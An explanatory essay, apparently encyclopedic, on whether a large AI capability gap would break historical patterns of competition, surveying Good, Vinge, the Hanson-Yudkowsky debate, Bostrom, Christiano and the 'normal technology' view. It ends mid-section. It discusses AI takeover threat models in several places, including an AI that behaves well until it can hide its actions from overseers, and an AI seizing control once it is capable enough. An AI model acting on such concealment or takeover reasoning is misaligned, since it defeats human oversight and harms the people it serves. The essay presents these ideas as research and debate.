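# Intelligence as a discontinuity: whether a large capability gap breaks the historical patterns of competition

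## The claim and its main terms

The thesis that intelligence is a discontinuity is the claim that a large gap in capability between competitors breaks the historical patterns of competition. It grew out of writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where authors since the mid-twentieth century have asked what would happen if machines came to think far better than people, or if one group controlled such machines before anyone else had them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of those tasks.

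The claim starts from the premise that human rivals have always been fairly close to one another in intelligence. Better weapons or richer mines raise one side's odds of winning, but the other side can copy the weapons, trade, find allies, or wait for the new technique to spread, and over time most leads shrink. A regime of competition is the set of forces like these that together determine whether a lead shrinks, persists or grows. A capability gap is an enormous difference between two sides in their ability to reach goals across many kinds of task. Beyond some size of gap, according to the claim, the weaker side cannot understand what it would have to copy, has little to offer in trade, and loses every diplomatic contest. The stronger side then not only wins more often but also stops losing its lead, and the record of past rivalries becomes a poor guide to what happens next.

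*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the claim to countries, saying that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean a world with no authority above its states, where each has to look after its own safety.

The claim depends on the size of the gap between the leader's AI and its rivals'. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper sceptical that any country could get far enough ahead, grants that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with present-day systems. The same AI might not be enough against rivals who were only slightly behind. Supporters of the claim therefore need evidence both that a threshold exists and that somebody could cross it before the others closed the gap.

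### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

People who argue about this often turn out to mean different things by the word.

A discontinuity in ability is a sudden jump in what a system can do, far above the earlier trend. Suppose a laboratory's yearly models solve 10, then 13, then 17 per cent of a fixed set of engineering problems, and the next year's model solves 95 per cent. Technologies seldom improve this way. The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats guns as the normal case, since early firearms were worse than crossbows and improved gradually over centuries. It treats nuclear weapons as the exception, because a fission chain reaction does not happen at all until several breakthroughs are in place together.

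A discontinuity of consequence is a sharp change in effects on the world, which can happen even when ability rises smoothly. For example, a navy's codebreaking machine might take 10% less time each month to read an intercepted order. Enemy ships sail 24 hours after their orders go out, so the machine is useless while it takes 30 hours, then 27, then 24.3. The next month, the same 10% improvement brings the time to just under 22 hours, and the navy knows where the ships are going before they leave port.

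The growth rate can also simply rise. An economy that grows 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. If the rate rises gradually over some decades to 5 per cent, then 10, then 20, the doubling time falls to less than four years, without a sharp break between any one year and the next. If every country speeds up together, their ranking need not change.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. They might expect the laboratory's leap to 95 per cent but expect little to come of it, because the model leaks to competitors within a week or because the factories that would use its designs take ten years to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues for a sharp consequence without any jump in ability. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a soft takeoff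 is a gradual one. Faster growth can also happen on its own. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warns against confusing a runaway increase in machine intelligence with a general economic speedup, and cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the world economy doubles within months although no agent in it is smarter than a human.

Usage in the literature makes the confusion worse. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden step in either ability or its rate of improvement as a discontinuity, and calls takeoff "continuous" as long as a single accelerating trend covers it. Takeoff that is continuous in this sense can still be very fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the essay quotes as the main defender of continuity, expects AI that could make the economy grow by 50 per cent a year to arrive some years before AI that could make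 it grow by 100 per cent.

The claim concerns consequences for competition. A jump in ability would be one way to produce them, and accelerating growth might be another, so evidence against a jump does not by itself refute the claim.

### Where the idea came from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins its account of rapid machine takeover with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described how this might happen. Good (1962) imagined engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger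 and more economical one.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, condensed this into a widely quoted argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument assumes, without saying so, that the process repeats, with the first system building a second, the second building a third, and each better at building than the last.

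Good added a way for a very large gap to open from inside the research process. He did not show that the process would keep going, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. His argument concerns a gap between machines and humanity as a whole, not between competing firms or states. He also thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000, which was wrong.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that an intelligence explosion would limit what people can predict. He first wrote about a coming "Singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and made the case more fully ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) compares how fast different processes solve problems. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works,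 while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials much faster still would bring "a regime as radically different from our human past" as that past is from the life of other animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded".

Vinge's argument is the direct ancestor of the view that history is a poor guide. He acknowledged that he could offer only analogy for what would happen in the months after the event, and he chose the rise of humankind. He was more confident about the period leading up to it, when he expected ordinary rivalry to operate at full strength. He argued that each advance in automation brings such military and economic benefits that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

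In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question over several weeks of blog posts, which are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast and local rise in one AI's capability, over weeks or hours, to a level far above everything around it. Both men thought machine intelligence would make growth much faster than it is today, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single system could pull ahead of the rest of the world because self-improvement creates a feedback loop that did not exist in the past. Hanson expected a whole economy of AIs and their owners to improve together. The debate thus separated the speed of a takeoff from its location, and location matters more for competition. The two also disagreed about which past events were similar enough to learn from.

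About fifteen years after the debate, the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the side predictions that could by then be checked. It credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI to arrive before digital copies of human brains, but judged Hanson's overall record modestly better because he had expected that AI designs would converge on shared standards and that computing power would drive progress. Shared designs are evidence against a purely local takeoff, since one laboratory's improvement then helps the others. But none of these predictions tested what happens once a large capability gap exists.

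*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the end state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and whatever else counts that is large enough to put "complete world domination" within the holder's reach. The definition doesn't require the holder to use the advantage, or specify how it arises, so it could come from an intelligence explosion, a slow build-up or a single weapon. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that the power to destroy the world falls well short of the power to rule it.

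A capability gap would have to be very large to give one team a decisive advantage. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant cited 10,000-fold as the rise in productivity that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

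More recent work has tried to state the disagreement without assuming either answer. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback makes a lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The sign of such a regime is that the gap shifts from narrowing to widening, which can begin while the gap is still small.

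### Growth, diffusion and past cases

Exponential growth means growth at a fixed percentage rate. Something that grows 7 per cent a year doubles about every ten years. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate keeps rising, so the doublings come closer together. If each doubling took half as long as the one before (ten years, five, two and a half), an infinite number of them would fit into twenty years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in a finite time, and shows that some super-exponential curves never do.

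When progress speeds up, a rival can stay the same length of time behind the leader yet fall further behind in ability. If a follower is always one year behind and ability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to three months and stays there, the same one-year delay soon makes the leader sixteen times as capable. For this reason, Ord expects AI that improves AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even against a rival only a few months behind.

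Diffusion, the spread of a technology or an idea from those who have it to those who do not, tends to narrow a capability gap. It happens through sale, imitation, migration of skilled people, or theft. AI may be unusually easy to steal, since a trained model is a file of numbers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if well-funded thieves cannot be kept out, no one will hold a huge lead for long. But diffusion can be slow. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), notes that the Industrial Revolution let the industrialising nations pull ahead of the rest of the world after centuries in which most economies had grown at similarly slow rates.

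A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. If 3 out of 100 pioneering firms still led their industries fifty years later, a forecaster who knew nothing else about a new pioneer would give it a 3 per cent chance of doing the same. The estimate depends on which set of cases, called the reference class, the forecaster chooses. If the class for AI is technologies such as the steam engine and electricity, the base rate for one owner coming to rule the world is zero, but if it is the appearance of humans among the other primates, there is only one case, and in it the newcomer took nearly everything. Hanson's reference class was also small. He counted at most three bursts of mutually improving tools in history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

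### The positions and what divides them

There are three positions on the claim. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that a large enough capability gap would disable the forces that restore balance and make the leader unassailable. Hanson and Christiano expect growth to become extremely fast, but with trade, imitation and coalitions still working at a higher speed. A more conservative camp expects firms and institutions to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity, so that early leads erode before they become decisive.

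They part on these questions:

- What does the rise of humans show? Our species came to dominate the others after a fairly modest change in the brain, but accumulated culture may have done much of the work.
- How far does greater ability decide a contest in which luck, numbers, resources and missing information also count?
- When does a lead feed on itself, and when does trade protect the weaker side?
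- Could AI that does AI research open a gap of the required size, or would improvements become too hard to find?
- How quickly can ability change the physical world, where factories take years to build and many experiments cannot be hurried?
- When do base rates mislead? Anyone who thinks that AI falls outside every available reference class has to say what makes it different, and why that difference bears on competition.

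## The case that a large gap changes how competition works

The case below combines arguments by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

1. Intelligence, in the sense of a general ability to reach goals, produces tools, weapons, money and institutions. It is therefore not one input to success among many.
2. Human minds of nearly constant design made all of economic history. The record never varied the factor in question, so it cannot show what happens when that factor changes.
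3. Imitation, trade, alliances and political checks kept past rivals in balance because the rivals were roughly equal in mind.
4. Machines could be far more intelligent than people, and one agent or group could have such machines while its rivals had nothing close.

If all four hold, the old balancing forces would fail, and the leader would keep or extend its lead.

The argument depends most on the premise about parity of mind. Without it, the other premises show only that nobody knows what a large gap would do, which is no reason to expect a permanent leader. Defenders have also offered the least direct evidence for this premise.

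### Intelligence as the source of other advantages

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers, as a chess program steers a game towards winning positions. Humans can do this in many more domains than other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Human engineers are also more efficient than natural selection, which produces good designs but takes far longer.

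In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that guns are a product of intelligence, in reply to the common claim that intelligence is no match for a gun. He makes the same argument about money, which people invented. Bostrom likewise credits the human brain with complex social organisation as well as technical and scientific advances. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares applies the point to machines. People shape their surroundings through the tools, plans and technology that their intelligence lets them make, so he expects the decisions of highly intelligent AI systems to shape the future.

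Yudkowsky's essay also describes competition before humans, when predators and prey ran countless arms races. When one species grew a shell, another evolved to crack it, and when one became poisonous, another evolved a tolerance. Many species lost, but none won outright. An observer who knew only that record would have had no reason to think an ultimate weapon was possible.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks the case depends on how intelligence is defined. He argues that if it is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it is skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure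 steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, with no single AI outthinking the rest.

The circularity is real, but researchers can avoid it by first measuring ability on a wide range of tasks and then asking whether it predicts power. This makes the premise testable. Patel's examples of powerful individuals test it only within the human range. Height is a fairly poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, but that doesn't mean a player half as tall would do as well. His point about cooperation is harder to answer, because authority comes from other people, who can withhold it. One reader replied under Patel's essay that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories among the copies.

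### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

All the technological progress on record came from brains of about 1,250 cubic centimetres with the same main parts. Yudkowsky accepts that humans have evolved somewhat in the past ten thousand years but thinks the change is far too small to matter here. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to produce further gains, but they could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to get the equivalents of all three.

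Hanson's model of a world economy that doubles within months assumed that owners of computers could run as many copies of human minds as they could afford. Yudkowsky objected that the model left out faster, larger and better-designed minds, which he expected to matter much more than additional copies. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean the modeler considers it negligible.

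The central question is how much additional thinking power an agent gains by using its thinking power to improve itself, which Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment." He explains why the size of these returns matters using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

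The speed at which a chain reaction grows depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 rounds. Those rounds took two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerge only after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reactor's output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

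Yudkowsky sketches what different values would mean for an AI that works on itself:

- With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose that an amount of work w returns only the logarithm of w. Then 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting those raises the figure to 6.915, and another round adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit.
- With k slightly above 1, AI progress resembles the growth of the world economy. No single system counts for much beside billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
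- With k well above 1 and short rounds, an AI improves its own code or obtains more computers, and is soon doing better research than its makers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

A small lead easily becomes a large gap only in the last case. A competitor that started seven days behind could then face a system able to shut it down.

Nobody in 2008 had data that settled which case applied. Five years later, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its growth curves, the functions that relate cognitive investment to results, and say which historical observations would refute them. In the evidence he collected, exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in playing strength, but Intel's exponentially rising research effort produced exponentially faster chips. In many sciences, exponentially more investment may have produced a roughly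 constant amount of progress each year. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers these cases and that a good model would have to fit all of them.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments shows how such a test might work. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, doubled the speed of computers about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series would fit into three years. Yudkowsky does not believe these numbers, but he uses them to argue that sceptics must explain why chips would suddenly become much harder to improve just when AIs take over the work. But the human engineers kept up their pace with ever larger research budgets, so chips may have been getting harder to improve all along. A steep enough rise in difficulty would offset the AIs' extra speed without any sudden change.

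Yudkowsky thought that history already rules out most of the curves on which no intelligence explosion occurs, but he left the formal work as an open problem. He also admitted that if a model that looked trustworthy predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a fault in it.

### Steady pressure and abrupt results

Growth curves of this kind do not have to contain a jump. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described how a steady push can produce results that look discontinuous from a distance.

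One way is a cascade, in which each development makes a different one easier. Farming kept people in one place and made their work regular, which led to repeated trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. It also produced surpluses and cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happened in human evolution. In his view, each improvement opened the way to the next, so our ancestors advanced faster even though selection pressure was no stronger than before.

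A cycle feeds the output of a process back into the same process, as the reactor did. Pulling a control rod out slightly further may raise k only from 0.9994 to 1.0006, but the reaction then keeps growing instead of levelling off or dying away.

Yudkowsky added insights, meaning pieces of knowledge, such as calculus, that make a whole range of problems easier to solve. Insights often lead to other insights, but they do not cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful. Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, and that only the few large ones give a permanent advantage.

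All this shows that an abrupt outcome is possible for AI, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Fermi used a theory to calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds well enough to make a comparable calculation. Farming and writing also spread to societies that lacked them, so others can still catch up even after a dramatic cascade.

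### The 2025 version

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they grant that progress can look incremental. The research organisation METR, for instance, has found a roughly exponential trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

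Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a smooth trend can still cross a threshold, as they believe the human lineage did when its brains gradually grew. Lacking an ability such as long-term memory might hold AI back until someone adds it, and then its other abilities would suddenly work together. They don't claim to know where such a threshold lies. A model three or four times larger might be enough to cross it, or the next step might take a new design and a decade of research.

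They then say that their conclusion requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. It does not require a sudden jump or an AI that improves itself. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one leaves less time to respond. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument for catastrophe before criticising it, also allows for a route in which AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future.

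Giving up the jump makes the case easier to defend, but it also changes which gap the case is about. The book describes a gap between AI and humanity. If several laboratories' systems improve steadily and stay close to one another, people could fall hopelessly behind the machines while no laboratory, state or AI gains a lasting lead over its peers. Yudkowsky described such a world in 2013, in which AIs trade improvements among themselves and humans are left out because a new algorithm does not transfer to a human brain. An AI that grows rich by investing a little better than everyone else is also winning under the existing rules of competition. For a large gap to open between competitors, either improvement has to be fast enough to turn a short delay into a big difference in ability, or something has to stop the followers from copying.

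### Parity and the checks on power

*AI can win a conflict against us* explains why trade might depend on rivals having similar intelligence. A weak AI might obey people, and one of about equal power might make deals with them, but a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. On this view, the stronger side trades only as long as trading leaves it better off than taking what it wants.

A follower can catch up by imitation only if it can use what the leader knows. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge soon crosses borders, which keeps the economy with the most knowledge from pulling further and further ahead. When he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not catch up with our ancestors this way because our ancestors' genetic improvements never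 reached them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing checks on power, whether inside a government or a company or among rival countries, "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. A government that automated its main functions would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power.

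Automated government can be dangerous even if no one can out-think anyone else. Officials who can refuse orders are a check on a ruler because the ruler needs officials, and a machine that is merely competent at their work removes that need. Because this check depends more on mutual need than on equal intelligence, it could fail long before a large capability gap opened.

Other checks might survive a large gap. Nuclear deterrence requires only that enough of the weaker side's missiles survive an attack. A far more intelligent opponent might find a way to disable them, but that would depend on submarines, sensors and warning times as well as the difference in intelligence. Chan and colleagues offer no historical cases to support their "only while", and they list several things that could preserve the checks. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it became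 superhuman in general. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might delay its inventions. The technology might spread or favour defenders.

### Which steps are deductive

Two steps in the argument follow by logic alone. If a factor never varied in the historical record, we cannot learn its effect from that record alone. And if every balancing force requires competitors to have similar intelligence, those forces fail when they no longer do. The other steps depend on evidence, and the premises fit together less well than they first appear to.

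If all past rivals had roughly equal minds, history cannot show that the balance between them depended on that equality rather than on something else they shared, such as being mortal, needing food or living on one planet. The premise that brains stayed constant therefore removes the most obvious evidence for the premise that parity kept rivals in balance. Defenders have to find support outside the history of human rivalry, which is why they rely so heavily on comparisons with other species.

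Defenders also use "intelligence" in two senses. They credit it with guns, money and institutions, which large groups developed over many generations, but when they say that history never varied it, they mean the design of individual brains. Groups of people with the same kind of brain have differed greatly in what they could do, as Britain and its less industrialised rivals did in the nineteenth century. If intelligence means what groups can do, those rivalries are evidence about capability gaps that either side can use. A defender can reply that the rivals were able to learn from Britain because their people had the same kind of brain.

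Even if the old forces failed, new ones could replace them, or the leader could break apart. Yudkowsky's picture of a takeoff by one project requires the winning AI to remain a single coherent agent as it spreads over more and more hardware, but on the opposing view, a large AI has to split into parts with their own goals.

Whether any project could get far enough ahead is a separate empirical question. The one-project scenario also assumes that there are few leading projects, that they keep their research largely secret, and that their AI designs are too different for improvements to pass between them. Yudkowsky thought that high enough returns on reinvestment would make these conditions unnecessary. For example, if a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to make the same discovery in that time, though he called this example too extreme to be plausible.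 He also partly conceded Hanson's point about sharing, because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to publish their code.

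## The case that historical patterns continue, at high speed or at low

Many people who follow AI closely doubt that any leader could gain a permanent lead over its rivals. Christiano and, in part, Hanson expect AI to speed up the world enormously, and the old balancing forces to speed up with it. The philosopher David Thorstad, the futurist Ramez Naam and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani also doubt that the world will speed up so much. They expect the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies to slow AI too.

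### Nearly as good, slightly earlier

Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay and defended it against Yudkowsky in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their exchange. Christiano starts from the premise that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will already be making money from one that is only very powerful.

Christiano expects that by the time an AI capable of taking over the world is technically possible, competitors will have spent trillions of dollars on AI and will own systems close behind the best one. Suppose a firm could take over the world with an AI that cost a billion dollars to train. Six months earlier, half a billion would probably have bought a system that could transform the world without conquering it, and its owner's six months of extraordinary profits would have attracted other investors. Christiano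 applies the same reasoning to war, where a state that hopes to win everything with next year's AI would face rivals whose armed forces already use this year's.

The case for continuity doesn't require slow progress. Christiano expects AI to help build better AI, and he can imagine the whole field doubling its productivity, then doubling it again in six months, then again in three. But if one laboratory's AI could reach superintelligence in a day, he thinks an earlier AI could have done it in a month, and so would have got there first.

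Christiano allows for leaps in neglected fields. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017 after improving much faster than earlier programs had. Christiano attributes this to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He doesn't expect a similar leap in AI as a whole, because so many well-funded teams will already have taken the easy gains. He told Yudkowsky that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to a trillion dollars in a single year. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

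### The output-doubling test

Christiano made the disagreement measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano calls his prediction a slow takeoff, although it implies faster growth than the world economy has ever had. AI Impacts found only two periods, both before 3000 BC, in which world output seems to have broken the same pattern.

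*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can replace people at any job, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Taking human output as 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary human growth would complete the doubling. Christiano would be right, but only just. Few people living through this would call it slow, because AI would have gone from about 1 per cent of the economy to three quarters of it within five years.

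Christiano would be wrong if AI output grew faster, for example tenfold each year. The economy's first one-year doubling would then begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, before the economy had completed a four-year doubling.

The test measures how growth accelerates regardless of who owns the output, so a single firm could in principle produce all of it. Christiano bases his conclusion about competition on his argument that investors would see enormous profits for several years, which would give them time to back a rival.

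### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its usual trend until a superintelligence kills everyone. If output ever doubles in a single year, he expects the cause to be machines consuming the solar system, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

He thinks useful AI will run into rules and institutions long before it raises economic output. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He makes the same complaint about houses, aeroplanes and self-driving cars. An AI able to overthrow governments, however, would not need their approval. He thinks greater intelligence now brings economic rewards only when it is great enough to get around the rules.

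A dangerous AI might also behave well until it could hide everything it was doing, because hiding even 95 per cent would leave it at risk of being caught. A small improvement in concealment would then change its behaviour completely.

Yudkowsky's most general objection is that 95 per cent of the technology seldom brings even 10 per cent of the effect. He asks which company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices the rise from 5 to 15, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

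Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and that it would be strange if every country refused to build them. He also thought that if a world-ending AI could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too.

Yudkowsky argues well that output is a poor warning sign, because it lags behind ability wherever people need permission to use a technology. But his own view is hard to check for the same reason, since he expects ordinary growth right up to the end. In 2021 he and Christiano looked for a bet that would resolve sooner, and settled on Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing system, as an example. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming a great deal before anything dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said that neither five years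 of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would much surprise him. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Christiano deserves some credit for that, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who allowed for useful systems along the way and denied only that people could learn much from them about the last step.

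### Hanson on why one winner is unlikely

Christiano's rivals stay close because they all invest early. Hanson's stay close because each of them depends on the others' improvements.

In their blog debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company that Hanson called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to make better tools, and such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly.

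He offered Douglas Engelbart as a real attempt. Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, set out to build computer tools that would make the team better at building such tools. The inventions changed the world, but other people did most of the work of developing and selling them, and Engelbart's laboratory never became dominant.

Hanson thinks people are too ready to imagine self-sufficient systems, such as space colonies that need nothing from Earth, even though economies have grown by becoming more interdependent. A secretive AI laboratory would still need chips, electricity and money from outside. It would also have to match, on its own, every improvement its competitors were buying from one another. A laboratory that sold its AI could spend the income on the best work of hundreds of other firms. Hanson therefore expects growth to become very rapid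 across the whole network of firms, with large rewards for the leaders, though they would still need the others.

Engelbart's work is a weak test of this for AI because his tools helped people write, organise and share documents, but people still did all the thinking. An AI that could carry out every step of AI research would come much closer to what UberTool needed. The evidence so far has gone against Hanson's expectation that digital copies of human brains would come first, but his argument about trade requires only that leaders gain more by exchanging improvements than by hoarding them. That is plausible while several firms are selling similar models, but less so for a firm that thinks it is about to win outright.

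### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the slower view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though both transformed society. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

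Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI method has little effect until somebody turns it into a product, people start using the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage has its own pace, and where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people of the Stone Age but vastly more power, because they have better technology. A highly intelligent AI would similarly need equipment, access and other people's cooperation, and those who controlled these could use AI tools of their own.

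Critics answer that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a single year. It also cites a statement by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that AI writes 30 per cent of the company's code. Such figures show that not all adoption has to take decades. They are weaker evidence of how fast institutions change, since a lawyer who drafts a brief in an hour may still wait months for a court date.

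In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, though the word "normal" might suggest otherwise, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, often called recursive self-improvement, and are founding a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards it. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

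Kapoor and colleagues do not accept that superintelligence would remove the remaining obstacles. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They see this delay as the place to start work, because people can redesign trials and regulators, and how fast they do so will determine how soon patients benefit.

They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as its test scores suggest. Most tests use tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, and AI has improved rapidly on those tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

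In a separate comment on a chart of automated work at Anthropic, Narayanan lists several things that people often conflate: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code and release new versions somewhat faster, but he sees no clear evidence that their users are much better off. He also worries that if researchers everywhere rely on similar models, their ideas will become more similar, so each researcher will produce more while the field advances more slowly.

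Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to describe, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did everything that could be specified. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control. He makes one important exception, which is that people could lose that control if AI ran the entire process of building its successors without them. He thinks regulators should watch for this closed loop rather than for large amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear the same process, but they and Narayanan disagree about how likely it is and whether people would allow it.

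### Why improvement might slow down

Organisations matter less if an AI can improve itself without them. But Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that self-improvement would slow down too.

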